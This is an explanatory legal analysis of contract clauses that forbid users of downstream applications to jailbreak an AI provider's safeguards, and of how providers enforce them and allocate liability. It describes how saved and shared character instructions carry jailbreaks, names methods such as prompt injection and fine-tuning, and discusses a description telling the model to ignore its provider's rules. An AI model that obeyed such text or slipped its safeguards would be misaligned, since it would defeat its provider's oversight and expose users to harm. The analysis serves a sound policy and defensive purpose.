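# Contractual bans on circumventing an AI model provider's safeguards through downstream applications, and their enforcement

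## How a model reaches users through an application, and who agrees to what

Many products that people use to chat, write or role-play run on an AI model made by another company. That company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, is the model provider, and it sells access to the model. A developer builds a product, called the application, on the model and holds the account with the provider. The person who uses the application, the end user, usually has no such account. Providers use safeguards, meaning any measures that limit harmful use, such as training the model to refuse some requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use and limiting access. Some end users write instructions to defeat these safeguards. Contracts commonly forbid this with a circumvention clause, a term that bans bypassing safeguards or trying to.

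A person who writes an instruction meant to circumvent a provider's safeguards has often never agreed to anything with that provider. The person accepted the terms of, for example, a storytelling application, and the application's developer accepted the provider's terms. How effective a ban is in that arrangement depends on the route a message takes and on who promised what to whom.

### From the user to the model and back

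Suppose a storytelling application lets users write their own characters, and a user types a line of dialogue. The developer has the first chance to act, because it decides who may register and can run its own filter over the line before it leaves the application.

Next the application assembles a request to the model, which contains much more than the user's new message. Nothing carries over automatically, because each request is "independent and stateless", according to OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state*. The application therefore resends the earlier messages with the new one, or has OpenAI store the conversation and refers to the stored copy. Storage saves the developer some work, but OpenAI still bills the earlier text as input with every request. The developer also adds its own instructions, for example about tone or forbidden subjects. According to OpenAI's technical reference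 *Create a conversation*, these instructions, given in the developer or system role, take precedence over the user's, given in the user role.

The request may go straight to the provider or through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which relays requests to the models of several providers. Under its *Terms of Service* (2026), OpenRouter may block any input it judges to break its rules, and it runs automatic checks for malware and known child sexual abuse material. Cloud companies also sell access to other firms' models, as Amazon does with Anthropic's Claude through its Bedrock service.

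The provider controls most of the safeguards that a jailbreaker wants to get past. Refusals come from training, so they are part of the model in every application that uses it. Filters run alongside the model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions real-time safeguards that may block or limit outputs. Anthropic's Safeguards Team also looks for breaches, and the company may warn, slow down, suspend or cut off anyone it suspects. A provider may loosen a safeguard for customers it has vetted, as Anthropic does for some work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. The model's answer then returns through the developer's application, where the developer can check it once more before the user sees it.

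A provider can review past conversations only if records of them exist, which depends partly on the developer's choices. For example, under its *Terms of Service* (2026) for business customers, SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), the maker of the Grok models, normally deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days, though it may keep what it needs longer to investigate a suspected violation. A developer can instead choose a zero-retention service, in which SpaceXSI deletes the text within an hour of completing the request and keeps no logs, even for safety purposes. After that, the conversation survives only if the developer or the user kept a copy, so a provider that could have blocked a message when it was sent may be unable to examine it the next day.

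### What changes when a user saves an instruction

A jailbreak instruction is text that someone writes to make a model produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. It reaches the model the same way as any other text, without a stolen password or a break-in. This is possible because a model receives its directions in the same form as users' messages, so a sentence in a story and an order to the model can look alike.

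A jailbreak instruction typed once reaches the model more than once, because the application resends the conversation with each request. But space for the conversation is limited. *Tokens*, a help page from JanitorAI, a site for chatting with invented characters, puts the limit at about 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for the site's own model (a token is a word or a piece of one). Once the chat fills that space, the oldest messages drop out. The character's personality, the scenario and certain saved prompts are still sent every time, however long the chat gets. SillyTavern, a program for chatting with characters on a model of the user's choice, also "always" includes character definitions in the request.

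A saved instruction is text that a user stores in an application, which then sends it with later messages. If the user starts a new chat with the same character, a jailbreak typed into the old chat is gone, but the application still sends a saved one. When the application runs on the developer's servers, a saved jailbreak is also easier to find, because it is stored in a database alongside the user's account rather than among thousands of typed lines.

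Users can also share saved instructions with other people. On Poe, a platform that offers many companies' models, users can create "prompt bots" by writing plain-text instructions for a model such as GPT-4 or Claude. The author can share the bot with friends and, as Poe's *How to create a prompt bot* explains, choose whether to make the prompt public. One person can write a jailbreak instruction that a hundred others trigger without reading it or knowing it is there. A rule against deliberate bypassing is therefore hard to apply to most of those users, though it fits the author well.

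OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* describes saved text that applies to all of a user's chats but is not passed on to people who open a shared link. A custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user has configured for some purpose, keeps its instructions when it is shared with other people by link or through a public store. (OpenAI plans to retire most custom GPTs on 11 December 2026 in favour of plugins, which also bundle reusable instructions, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*.) The builder of a custom GPT cannot see what other people say to it, and so cannot police its use. According to OpenAI's *Building and publishing a GPT*, OpenAI may automatically check a GPT against its policies before it reaches a wider audience, and a builder whose GPT is rejected can sometimes appeal. A check at this stage is useful because it covers every later user, although the builder can still edit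 the instructions afterwards.

### The chain of contracts

The first contract is between the provider and the developer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let a business use Claude to power products for its own customers and end users, and make the business responsible for all activity under its account. The second contract is between the developer and the end user. Poe's terms of 19 March 2026, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, make users responsible for ensuring that their bots do not violate "the policies of any third-party AI Models" the bots run on.

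Often the provider and the end user have no contract with each other. SpaceXSI's business terms create "no direct contractual relationship" with any end user, and the developer remains fully liable for what its end users do. SpaceXSI also allows a developer's customers to build further products for their own users, which can put more parties between the provider and the end user.

When someone uses Claude through Anthropic's own app, the *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are a contract between that person and Anthropic, and they include the usage policy. If one person writes a jailbreak instruction in Claude's own app and another writes the same instruction in a storytelling application that uses the same model, only the person using Claude's app has made any promise to Anthropic.

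Anthropic applies its usage policy to everyone who submits inputs, including "the end users of products or services integrating Claude". But on ordinary contract principles, a person who has accepted neither the policy nor any document that refers to it has made no promise to Anthropic. Anthropic can still block that person's messages, which requires control of the model but not a contract. To hold the person to a promise, Anthropic needs the developer's terms to include the rule, and even then the promise is made to the developer. Anthropic might be able to enforce that promise as a third-party beneficiary, which is someone outside a contract who may enforce it because the parties made it for that person's benefit. Whether a provider qualifies under a given application's terms depends on their wording and on the law that governs them.

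A provider's rules still apply when developers reach its model through an intermediary. A developer who uses a model through OpenRouter accepts both OpenRouter's terms and the model provider's, and must ensure that its own customers comply with both. Amazon's customers can find Anthropic's terms, including its usage policy, in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, a 2024 survey of 30 companies' policies, Klyman notes that providers' custom contracts with cloud companies and distributors often include use restrictions, but that it is unclear how far these contracts change the public policy.

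A usage policy lists the uses a provider forbids or restricts, and the provider's terms of service make it binding. The policy governs what people do with a model, as Klyman points out, whereas trained refusals and output filters control the model's own behavior.

Incorporation by reference makes a document part of a contract by naming it, without reprinting it. Anthropic's commercial terms incorporate its usage policy this way, so a developer who accepts the terms also accepts the policy.

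A flow-down clause requires a company to impose a provider's rules on the company's own customers and users. SpaceXSI, for instance, requires developers to keep legally enforceable terms with their end users that protect SpaceXSI at least as much as its own terms do.

Suspension cuts off access while the contract continues, and SpaceXSI's fees also continue. If the reason is a developer's misuse of the service, SpaceXSI must normally allow at least two business days to fix the problem. This requirement does not apply in cases such as illegal activity, an urgent security risk or repeated material violations.

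Either side may terminate SpaceXSI's agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice, or for a material breach that the other side fails to cure within 30 days of hearing about it.

Under OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025, the developer must indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims that relate to the developer's application or to use that breaks the agreement. This means the developer agrees to bear OpenAI's legal costs and liabilities for those claims.

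The developer bears most of the risk in this arrangement and is the only party that has contracts with both the provider and the end users. Because of an end user's conduct, the developer can lose its access to the model, have to pay for someone else's lawsuit, or lose some of the protection the provider gives in return. For example, OpenAI promises to cover developers against certain intellectual property claims over a model's output, but under its *Service terms* (2026) a developer can lose that cover because of what its end users knew or should have known.

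### Two questions

An application's terms can forbid its users to defeat safeguards that belong to someone else, just as a tenant can promise a landlord not to tamper with the electricity company's meter. It is harder to define what counts as defeating a safeguard. An end user who meets a refusal usually cannot tell whether it comes from the developer, an intermediary or the provider, and a refusal does not reliably show what the rules forbid. Anthropic states that running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation. Klyman notes that many companies train their models to be polite but do not prohibit users from generating impolite answers. Coaxing such a model into rudeness might breach a broadly worded circumvention clause but would not breach a narrow one.

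The contracts require little evidence for the quickest measures against a suspected breach. Once SpaceXSI "reasonably believes" that someone has broken its rules, it may throttle or block particular inputs and outputs without notice. SpaceXSI and the developer must then alert each other and investigate together, sharing logs when one reasonably asks for them. The developer must also suspend the offending user if SpaceXSI reasonably requests it. Microsoft and xAI have each gone further and sued, but winning a lawsuit takes evidence, not just a reasonable belief. Users have had little information about enforcement short of a lawsuit. Klyman reports that Stanford researchers found in 2023 that only three of ten leading providers disclosed how they enforced their usage policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

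## What the clauses forbid, and how they apply to instructions users save

A circumvention clause is usually one line in a long list of forbidden uses. Companies word it so differently that the same character description can break one application's rules and comply with another's. The clauses differ mainly in whose safeguards they protect, whether they cover failed attempts, whether they apply only to deliberate acts, and which methods they name.

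Seven texts show the range of companies that use these clauses. OpenAI and Cohere make models. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) govern ChatGPT and its other services for individuals, and Cohere's *Usage Policy* governs use of its services. Writer's *Acceptable use policy* covers a platform for generating text and other content, and AllToken's *Terms of Service* come from an intermediary. Poe's *Usage Guidelines* (2025) apply both to people who create bots and to people who chat with them. Fox's *Acceptable Use Policy* comes from a large media company, and POM's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) comes from a small company whose software runs AI agents, models that carry out tasks with some independence.

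| Company | Whose safeguards | Does a failed attempt count? | Intent | Methods named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own | Not expressly | Not mentioned | None |
| Cohere | Its own, judging by the context | Yes ("aim to") | Required | Jailbreaking, prompt injection, automation |
| Writer | Its own | Yes ("seek to") | Implied for attempts | "Jailbreak", without a definition |
| AllToken | Its own and the model providers' | Yes | Implied | Prompt injection, jailbreak techniques, adversarial inputs, fine-tuning |
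| Poe | Its own and those in the models | Yes ("seeks to") | Implied | None |
| Fox | No owner named | Yes | Implied, and in part express | None |
| POM | The model providers' | Yes | Implied, and judged partly by design | Prompts, instructions, agent configurations |

### Whose safeguards a clause protects

OpenAI forbids users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations we put on our Services". This covers nearly every safeguard in ChatGPT, because OpenAI both makes the model and runs the application. OpenAI uses the same words in its *Teacher Access Terms* (2026), where the "Services" are a version of ChatGPT for schools.

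The wording covers less when a developer copies it for an application that runs on another company's model. Suppose a storytelling application runs on Claude and its terms protect only the measures "we put on our Services". The developer added a word filter, while Anthropic trained Claude to refuse certain requests and runs its own filters. A user who gets past Anthropic's safeguards without bypassing the word filter can reasonably argue that the clause doesn't apply.

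Writer's ban on overriding safety features "built into our Services" would suit that developer better. The phrase covers features by where they are, and a trained refusal is in the model, which is part of the product. The user could reply that a company wanting to protect someone else's safeguards can easily name them, as AllToken does. Courts commonly resolve real doubt about a standard form against the company that wrote it, so relying on either phrase would be risky for the developer.

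AllToken's clause covers measures "implemented by AllToken or by the underlying model providers", so it clearly includes the providers' safeguards. Poe's clause covers safety protections "within Poe or the LLMs powering the bots" (LLMs are large language models). That clearly includes trained refusals, but arguably not a filter that a provider runs alongside its model. Poe also makes the creation and use of bots subject to the providers' own policies, including OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which ban "circumventing our safeguards". "Our" refers to OpenAI there, so the ban covers OpenAI's filters even if Poe's own clause does not.

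DataRobot's *AI Policy* also uses this method. People who use a third party's product through DataRobot must follow that provider's terms "as though" they had gone to the provider directly. The developer doesn't have to describe anyone's safeguards, and if its terms refer to the current version of a provider's policy, they don't need updating when the provider changes its rules. But users have to find the relevant rule in the provider's document. AllToken's customers must comply with the policies of at least six named providers, and where AllToken's terms and a provider's policy conflict, the stricter one applies.

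POM's clause on AI safety measures is the reverse of OpenAI's, protecting only the measures of "upstream AI model providers", though other clauses protect POM's own security and usage controls. POM also forbids attempts to bypass the providers' usage policies, which are rules rather than technical barriers. A user could therefore breach the clause by deliberately getting material the policies forbid from a model that never refused.

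A developer can forbid all this without owning the safeguards, because users are making promises only about their own conduct. It also has good reason to want those promises. POM lists compliance with its providers' terms as one purpose of its policy. AllToken warns customers that a provider may require AllToken to end their access to particular models, and it makes customers impose substantially equivalent rules on their own end users.

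Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required its prior approval for services that let third parties access its models directly. Applications that only use the models to power their own features don't need it.

### Attempts, intent and methods

Most of the seven companies forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, which are much easier to prove than successful bypasses. A model may refuse a jailbreak instruction in one chat and follow it in the next. If a clause covers only successful bypasses, the developer has to wait for a bad answer and then needs a record of it. A saved instruction is in the developer's database whether or not it has ever worked.

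In OpenAI's consumer terms, the ban on bypassing safeguards doesn't mention attempts, although another item in the same list forbids users to "attempt to or assist anyone to" reverse engineer the service. This difference is only weak evidence that OpenAI left failed bypasses out on purpose, because it presents the items as examples of "illegal, harmful, or abusive activity", and a determined but failed attempt might well be abusive. OpenAI may also suspend anyone whose use could cause harm.

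An application can forbid attempts to break its rules but act only on those that succeed. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, asked four companion services how they had handled harmful material between July and September 2025. According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, Character.AI banned or suspended users when it detected new child sexual abuse material in the model's answers, but not when it detected references to such material in users' prompts. A prompt is often better evidence of what the user wanted.

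Words like "attempt" and "seek" require intent, because people don't attempt things by accident. Under AllToken's clause, a user who tries to get past a filter and fails has therefore broken the rule, but one who gets past it by mistake hasn't. OpenAI's wording, taken literally, covers the mistake but not the failed attempt, though OpenAI probably doesn't want to punish accidents.

Cohere is more explicit. It forbids activities that "aim to" interfere with safety features or "otherwise intentionally bypass restrictions of the Cohere Services". Fox forbids attempts to circumvent safety filters and forbids users to "intentionally direct" the product to act against Fox's policies. The second ban is useful because a trained refusal isn't strictly a filter, so the first ban might not cover it.

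POM comes closest to describing a saved jailbreak. It forbids users to craft "prompts, instructions, or agent configurations specifically designed to elicit outputs" that break a provider's usage policy. This lets POM judge intent from the text itself. Writing the text is a breach even if nobody ever sends it to a model. But a user who copies the text from a forum hasn't crafted anything, so POM would need its broader ban on attempts to cover that user. POM also considers intent when deciding how severe the penalty should be.

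AllToken names the most methods, including prompt injection, adversarial inputs and fine-tuning. Prompt injection usually means putting instructions for a model into material it will read, such as a web page. Adversarial inputs are designed to make a model fail. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, which can make a model less likely to refuse requests. Users can learn from a list like this what the company has in mind, and because AllToken introduces its list with "including", a new method isn't exempt. The word "jailbreak" alone is less informative, and Writer puts it in quotation marks without defining it. People use the word for anything from an elaborate attack to asking a chatbot to swear.

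Writer allows people to circumvent its measures with its specific written permission. OpenAI grants exceptions to some of its rules case by case, but each applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions. OpenAI also separately bans "unsolicited safety testing", which puts people who test safeguards without such permission in a weaker position.

### Characters that users write

On AI character platforms, ordinary users write saved instructions when they give a character a personality and a backstory, then publish it for others to chat with. A platform may list hundreds of thousands of characters, most of them made by users.

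*Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2026), presented at the computer security conference NDSS, measured how these characters respond to harmful questions. The study covered 16 of the most visited platforms, including Character.AI, JanitorAI and SpicyChat. On each one, the researchers chose the 100 most popular characters and 100 others at random, about 3,200 in all.

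The researchers used 5,000 of the harder questions from SALAD-Bench, an existing collection for testing model safety. The questions covered 16 categories, such as fraud, defamation and dangerous information. Each character received 50 questions, so a platform's popular characters together answered the full set, and so did its random characters. The researchers opened a new chat for every question and asked it twice in a row, because some characters always begin with a fixed reply. An automated judge rated the combined answer from 1 to 5, with 3 or above counting as unsafe. The researchers didn't count adult content as unsafe where the platform allowed the character to produce it.

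On average, the platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions. Ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 17.7% on the same questions without playing a character. Newer models have since replaced these ten. The platforms ranged from just under 39% for LoveScape to about 80% for Joyland, while every general-purpose model stayed below 25%.

These figures don't measure the rate of circumvention. The researchers didn't add jailbreak techniques to the questions, and they usually couldn't see a character's full definition, so they can't tell how many creators had written instructions against safeguards. Many platforms also fine-tune their models for less restricted conversation, which may have weakened the models' refusals before users wrote any instructions. Because the general-purpose models weren't playing characters, the comparison can't separate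 the effect of role-play from the effect of the platforms' own changes.

Differences between characters on the same platform are better evidence that what users write matters. On all 16 platforms, Wei and colleagues found more variation between characters than chance would produce if the characters were equally safe. Villains' rate of unsafe answers was more than 15 percentage points above their platform's average. Cruel characters were about 13 points above average, and humble ones about 10 points below. These are correlations, but it isn't surprising that a model playing a cruel character gives unsafe answers more often.

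According to the paper, people who write such characters may not mean any harm. A user may create an unsafe character by accident, or may want one that is unsafe in one way and get one that is unsafe in several. For instance, a reader expects a fictional criminal to be nasty but may not expect real advice on committing fraud.

The paper also does not call for platforms to remove every unsafe character. It says a world of only inoffensive characters "would lack depth". The accompanying conference slides describe a trade-off between safety and having authentic characters and creative freedom. In their example, a user tells Asuka, a sharp-tongued anime character, about feeling suicidal. With strict training, the model drops the character and recites a standard refusal. With strict filtering, the user sees only a notice that the platform has blocked the content, and may cancel the subscription.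 With neither, the model stays in character and replies with cruelty that could endanger the user.

Platforms have a commercial reason to accept that risk. Popular characters were less safe than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. Wei and colleagues propose that platforms document each character's safety and let users choose the level they want. This seems reasonable for insults or gore, but less so for the suicidal user, who may be in no state to choose. Users also can't waive a model provider's rules by choosing a different level.

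To make such labels possible, the researchers trained a classifier to identify the less safe characters from features such as occupation and personality. It scored 0.81 on the F1 measure, which combines how many unsafe characters a classifier finds with how often its warnings are right (1 is perfect). The researchers left borderline characters out of the test, so a platform that had to classify every character should expect a lower score, though it could also read the full definitions, which might improve the result. A platform could sensibly use the classifier to decide which characters to review. But it would be poor evidence that someone broke a circumvention clause, because it predicts what a character will say and not why its author wrote it.

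Some applications do little checking of their own. During the period that the Australian regulator eSafety examined, neither Chub AI nor Nomi checked inputs and outputs across all the models it used, and neither had staff dedicated to safety or moderation. If the terms of such an application only forbid bypassing "our" safeguards, the clause may protect very little.

### A model clause and five cases

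A developer could combine the more useful parts of these texts in one sentence:

> You must not write, save, share or use anything you know is meant to bypass a safeguard on an AI model, even if the bypass doesn't work, unless the company responsible for the safeguard has allowed it in writing or through a setting offered to you. This applies to both our safeguards and the model provider's.

The sentence covers both the developer's and the provider's safeguards, as AllToken's does. It also covers failed efforts to get around them, without using the word "attempt". Unlike POM's "craft", it includes people who save, share or use what someone else wrote. The most debatable word is "know", which protects people who make honest mistakes but gives the developer more to prove.

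A user breaks the clause by saving a character description that tells the model to ignore its provider's rules, even if the model refuses every time. The developer doesn't need any answer from the model as proof, because the description shows what the user wanted. If the clause protected only "measures we put on our Services" and didn't mention attempts, the user could argue in defence that the rules were the provider's, not the developer's, and that the bypass never worked.

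A harder case is a description that says a robot "disobeys its makers", which could be an instruction to the model or just a common plot in robot stories. The developer should read the rest of the description to decide which it is. The line is probably fiction if the makers are characters in the story, but that is much harder to believe if the description names the company that supplies the model and tells the model to disregard that company's policies.

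Suppose a user writes a fictional villain, a poisoner who boasts about past murders. The user hasn't broken the clause, because portraying a wicked person isn't in itself an attempt to bypass a safeguard. Judging by the figures from Wei and colleagues, the poisoner seems more likely than a village baker to produce unsafe answers, but a higher risk doesn't show what the user intended. The developer can deal with the risk by filtering the answers, labelling the character or asking the user to revise it, without accusing anyone of a breach.

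The result changes if the author adds an instruction that does nothing for the story and is meant to stop the model from refusing. A poisoner in a novel can be frightening without a usable recipe, so a demand for one suggests that the fiction is a pretext. Content rules also still apply. OpenAI, for example, prohibits sexual or violent role-play involving minors, whether or not the user had to bypass a safeguard to get it.

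**A user rephrases a question after a refusal.** Suppose a nurse asks what dose of a painkiller is fatal and the model refuses to answer. The nurse then explains that a patient may have taken too much, and asks when to call for emergency treatment. This isn't a breach, because the nurse has given the model accurate information that it needs to apply the safeguard properly. The refusal may also have been a mistake. If someone who isn't a nurse makes up the same story to get the fatal dose, that person has broken the clause by knowingly using the story to defeat the refusal.

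The two sets of messages could be identical, so the developer may not be able to tell these people apart. The developer can learn more from a longer series of messages. For example, someone who disguises a request for the same forbidden detail in ten different ways is probably not trying to clarify it.

AI Prism's *Acceptable Use Policy* shows how an application can automate this judgment. AI Prism screens prompts and outputs with the safety filters of Google's Gemini. It treats one block as a warning, but records repeated blocks within a short period as a violation and may restrict the account. This system is simple to run and will catch some persistent jailbreakers. But AI Prism sets the filters to a strict threshold, so honest users who write about sensitive subjects, such as crime novelists or nurses, will also collect blocks quickly. Repeated blocks are a good reason to review a conversation,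 but they don't prove what the user was trying to do.

A model's output can also trigger a block. eSafety reports that Character.AI warned users to follow its rules when it filtered an output. A user may get this warning after sending an innocent message, if the character's reply is filtered.

**A user unknowingly imports a shared character that contains a jailbreak.** This user hasn't broken the clause, because they don't know what the text is for. They often can't find out, because most characters and platforms don't reveal the full definition, as Wei and colleagues note. The author who shared the character did know, so they have broken it. Read literally, OpenAI's "bypass" would cover the innocent user if the jailbreak worked, but Poe's "seeks to circumvent" wouldn't.

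Once a user has read the developer's notice about the jailbreak, they can no longer claim ignorance if they keep using it. A notice is therefore useful even when the developer does not intend to punish anyone.

A stricter clause might use the wording "know or should know". That would help against someone who picks a character because its public description advertises that it has no limits, and then claims not to have understood. But it would also encourage developers to blame casual users for not inspecting text that the platform hides from them. In the obvious cases, a developer can usually infer from the description that the user actually knew, so the stricter wording doesn't seem worth that risk.

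The developer can take the shared character down while it is still working out who knew about the jailbreak. Poe, for example, reserves the right to block or delete bots that break its rules or a model provider's. Removing the character stops the jailbreak for everyone who relies on that copy, and the developer doesn't have to find that any of them broke the rules. If users have made their own copies, the developer has to look for those too.

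**A customer changes a setting that the provider offers.** AllToken lets customers choose how strictly OpenAI's image model moderates their requests, with "auto" and "low" among the options. It passes the choice to OpenAI unchanged and adds no filter of its own. A customer who selects "low" deliberately weakens a safeguard, but this is not a breach because OpenAI allows it.

The contract has to include an exception for such settings. AllToken's circumvention clause forbids customers to "disable" or "manipulate" content filters, and someone could stretch those words to cover the setting. AllToken avoids this problem by describing the setting and its conditions in a separate clause.

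The permission also has limits. AllToken tells customers that OpenAI's permanent restrictions, such as the ban on child sexual abuse material, apply at every level. A customer who chooses "low" and then writes a prompt designed to defeat the remaining restrictions breaks the model clause. So does an end user who knowingly gets around the developer's choice of "auto", because the developer never offered its users "low". The model clause ends with the words "offered to you" to cover that end user.

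Settings can also make a safeguard stricter. When AI Prism sets Google's filters to a strict threshold, Google runs the filters but AI Prism decides how much they block. If a user evades them, the two companies could disagree about whose safeguard was evaded, but they don't need to settle this if the clause covers both companies' safeguards.

Settings leave better records than most suspected bypasses. AllToken may log the level a customer chose, along with the account, task and time, but it doesn't keep the prompt or image for abuse detection. It can therefore show that a customer chose "low" for a particular request, but it would need other evidence to show that the customer then tried to get past the remaining restrictions.

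## Anthropic's terms: the developer answers for its users

When someone jailbreaks Claude through a storytelling application, the application's developer can lose access to Claude under its contract with Anthropic. The developer can also owe Anthropic several times what it pays for the model in a year. Both can happen whether or not the developer knew about the jailbreak.

### How the ban reaches the developer

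Anthropic's commercial terms call the developer the "Customer" and the people who use its product "Users". Under clause D.2, both may use Claude only if they comply with the terms and certain other documents, including the usage policy. The clause can't bind users who never agreed to it, but other clauses let Anthropic suspend the developer, or claim money from it, when a user breaks the policy.

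Anthropic's March 2024 terms for customers who bought Claude through Google's Vertex service required developers only to use "reasonable efforts" to make their users comply (Anthropic, 2024). A developer that screened its users and acted on complaints could say it had met that requirement, even if it failed to stop one jailbreaker. D.2 has no such qualification today. The terms AWS publishes for Claude on Bedrock are nearly identical to Anthropic's own, so developers who buy Claude through Amazon don't get more lenient terms.

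Unlike SpaceXSI, Anthropic doesn't expressly require developers to put its rules into their contracts with users. But a developer that leaves them out takes a risk, because it is responsible to Anthropic if its users break rules they never accepted. The developer in the previous section, whose terms protect only "measures we put on our Services", may be in this position.

The ban on circumventing safeguards has to come from the usage policy, because the "Use Restrictions" clause in the commercial terms, D.4, doesn't mention safeguards. That clause forbids developers to build competing products, resell Claude without approval, or reverse engineer or duplicate it. It also forbids them to attempt any of these things or support anyone else's attempts.

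### What the policy forbids

The current version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026. In a list headed "Do Not Abuse Our Platform", Anthropic tells people not to "intentionally bypass or interfere with capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails established within our products". This includes "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs", for example through jailbreaking or prompt injection. The rule doesn't apply if Anthropic has authorised the activity beforehand.

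This wording clearly covers Claude's trained refusals and Anthropic's filters, but it doesn't obviously cover a word filter that the developer added. Another part of the policy, however, forbids using Claude to circumvent the guardrails or terms of "other platforms or services", and a storytelling application is arguably such a service.

It is less clear whether a failed jailbreak breaks the rule. If the model refused, the user hasn't bypassed anything. But "interfere with" is broader than "bypass", and a user who writes a jailbreak has instructed the model whether or not it complies. A developer could reply that Anthropic expressly covered attempts in D.4 but not here. The developer would have trouble arguing that any ambiguity should count against Anthropic as the drafter, because under the commercial terms neither side counts as the drafter.

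Anthropic often won't need the circumvention rule, because the policy also bans certain uses, such as erotic chats, regardless of how the user got the response. Most of these bans don't require intent. If a chat turns erotic because a user unknowingly imported a character that contains a jailbreak, Anthropic could still say that someone used Claude for a forbidden purpose, and the developer would be responsible.

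Anthropic can add to the list of forbidden uses without the developer signing anything new. For example, the policy has banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward Anthropic's models since November. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the new version on 8 October, five weeks before it took effect. The developer of a storytelling application then had to consider whether a user who torments a character for weeks is being cruel to the character or to the model.

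The policy also covers end users, so a developer can't argue that it applies only to the instructions its own staff write. Under the policy, a block "does not by itself indicate a violation." This gives developers some help, but Anthropic can still consider a block together with other evidence, such as the user's other messages.

Anthropic can also now act on weaker evidence of a violation. Under its September 2023 policy, it acted if it "discover[ed]" a violation. The version before the current one, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, began "If we learn that you have violated our Usage Policy". Now Anthropic needs only to suspect that someone "may have violated" the policy. The new text also adds warnings and limits to the list of possible penalties, as ConductAtlas notes, which gives Anthropic milder measures to choose from.

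This change may matter less for developers than it seems, because the commercial terms require Anthropic to have a reasonable belief, which is more than a suspicion, before it suspends a developer. The terms don't rank the two documents, but a developer could fairly argue that the clause specifically about suspensions should prevail.

### From questions to termination

Anthropic can start by asking the developer for information. D.2 requires the developer to cooperate with reasonable requests that support compliance with the usage policy, including requests to verify its identity and how it uses Claude. If Anthropic notices that the storytelling application keeps sending the same forbidden request, it can ask what the application is for and where the messages come from.

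The developer's answer depends on what records it has kept. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools*, a help page for developers, recommends storing an ID with each request so that the developer can find specific content later. A developer that kept no records can truthfully say it doesn't know who wrote the jailbreak. That answer might satisfy the duty to cooperate, but it won't reassure Anthropic much.

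Anthropic may also send a developer a warning when forbidden activity across the developer's entire account reaches certain thresholds, according to the help page *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*. The page doesn't give figures for them. One user's failed jailbreak seems unlikely to reach them in a large application, but a popular shared character that contains a jailbreak could, because every chat with it adds to the total.

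The next two measures, suspension and termination, both cut off the developer's access but work quite differently. Anthropic can also end the contract without giving a reason, so the termination clause protects the developer less than it appears to.

| | Suspension | Termination for breach | Termination without a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic needs | A reasonable belief that the developer or any user is breaking the rules | A material breach by the developer | Nothing |
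| Notice | Reasonable efforts to give written notice, with no minimum period | 30 days, with details of the breach | 30 days |
| Chance to fix the problem | Yes, but possibly only after access stops | Yes, within the 30 days | None |
| The contract | Continues | Ends | Ends |

Developers should worry most about suspension, because it can happen the same day. Anthropic may suspend access to "any portion or all of the Services", so it could in principle block one model and leave the others running. Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to restore access once the developer has fixed the problem, if it can be fixed. Fixing a saved jailbreak would presumably mean deleting the character, looking for copies and dealing with the author.

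A developer that acts quickly may be able to prevent the suspension, because the clause applies when a user "is using" Claude in violation of the rules. If the developer has already removed the jailbreak and suspended its author, it can argue that nobody is still breaking the rules. Anthropic might answer that the same user could return under another name, or that the developer's weak controls are the real problem.

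A developer is unlikely to be compensated for a mistaken suspension. The terms exclude Anthropic's liability for any loss the suspension causes. The developer could argue that this exclusion doesn't apply because Anthropic's belief was unreasonable, but a separate clause bars either side from recovering lost profits or revenue. If the application lost $40,000 in subscriptions while it was offline, the developer would probably bear that loss.

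Termination for breach takes longer and requires more. The breach must be material, which roughly means serious enough to undermine the bargain, and a single user's jailbreak may not qualify if the developer dealt with it promptly. The developer also has 30 days to fix the breach. But Anthropic can also end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, in which case it doesn't have to prove a breach and the developer can't prevent termination by fixing one. If Anthropic has grounds for suspension, it can cut off access the same day it gives notice.

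The dispute procedure is too slow to help much. The two sides must first try to settle informally, and either may go to arbitration only if they haven't resolved the dispute within 45 days of the notice of dispute. By then a 30-day termination could already have taken effect. The terms don't prevent a developer from asking a court for equitable relief, such as an order restoring access, but the developer would need a persuasive case and the money to bring it quickly.

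The developer's indemnity survives the end of the contract, so a developer that stops using Claude in March could still receive a demand for payment in September over a conversation from February.

### Who pays when a third party sues

Suppose the storytelling application's developer has paid Anthropic $240,000 in the past 12 months. One of the application's users saves a jailbreak in a character description, uses it to make Claude write convincing false accusations against a local businesswoman, and publishes them. She sues Anthropic and wins $1.5 million.

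Under clause K.2, the developer must defend Anthropic against the claim and indemnify it for the judgment. The clause covers third-party claims related to a user's breach of the usage policy or to inputs, which the terms define as anything the developer or its users submit to Claude. A saved jailbreak is an input, so Anthropic may not have to prove that the user broke the policy.

The terms normally limit each side's liability to the fees the developer paid in the previous 12 months, which here is $240,000. But clause L.3.b removes that limit for obligations under the indemnity, so the developer owes the whole $1.5 million, more than six times its annual fees, plus the cost of the defence.

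Anthropic may also have losses of its own. Suppose it spends $400,000 investigating the jailbreak and repairing its filters, and loses some customers because of the publicity. The indemnity doesn't cover these losses because they aren't third-party claims. Anthropic would have to claim damages for breach of contract, and the ordinary limit in L.3.a would apply.

| Loss | Amount | The most the developer owes |
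|---|---|---|
| Judgment for the businesswoman | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Anthropic's investigation and repairs | $400,000 | $240,000 |
| Anthropic's lost profits and goodwill | Any amount | Nothing |
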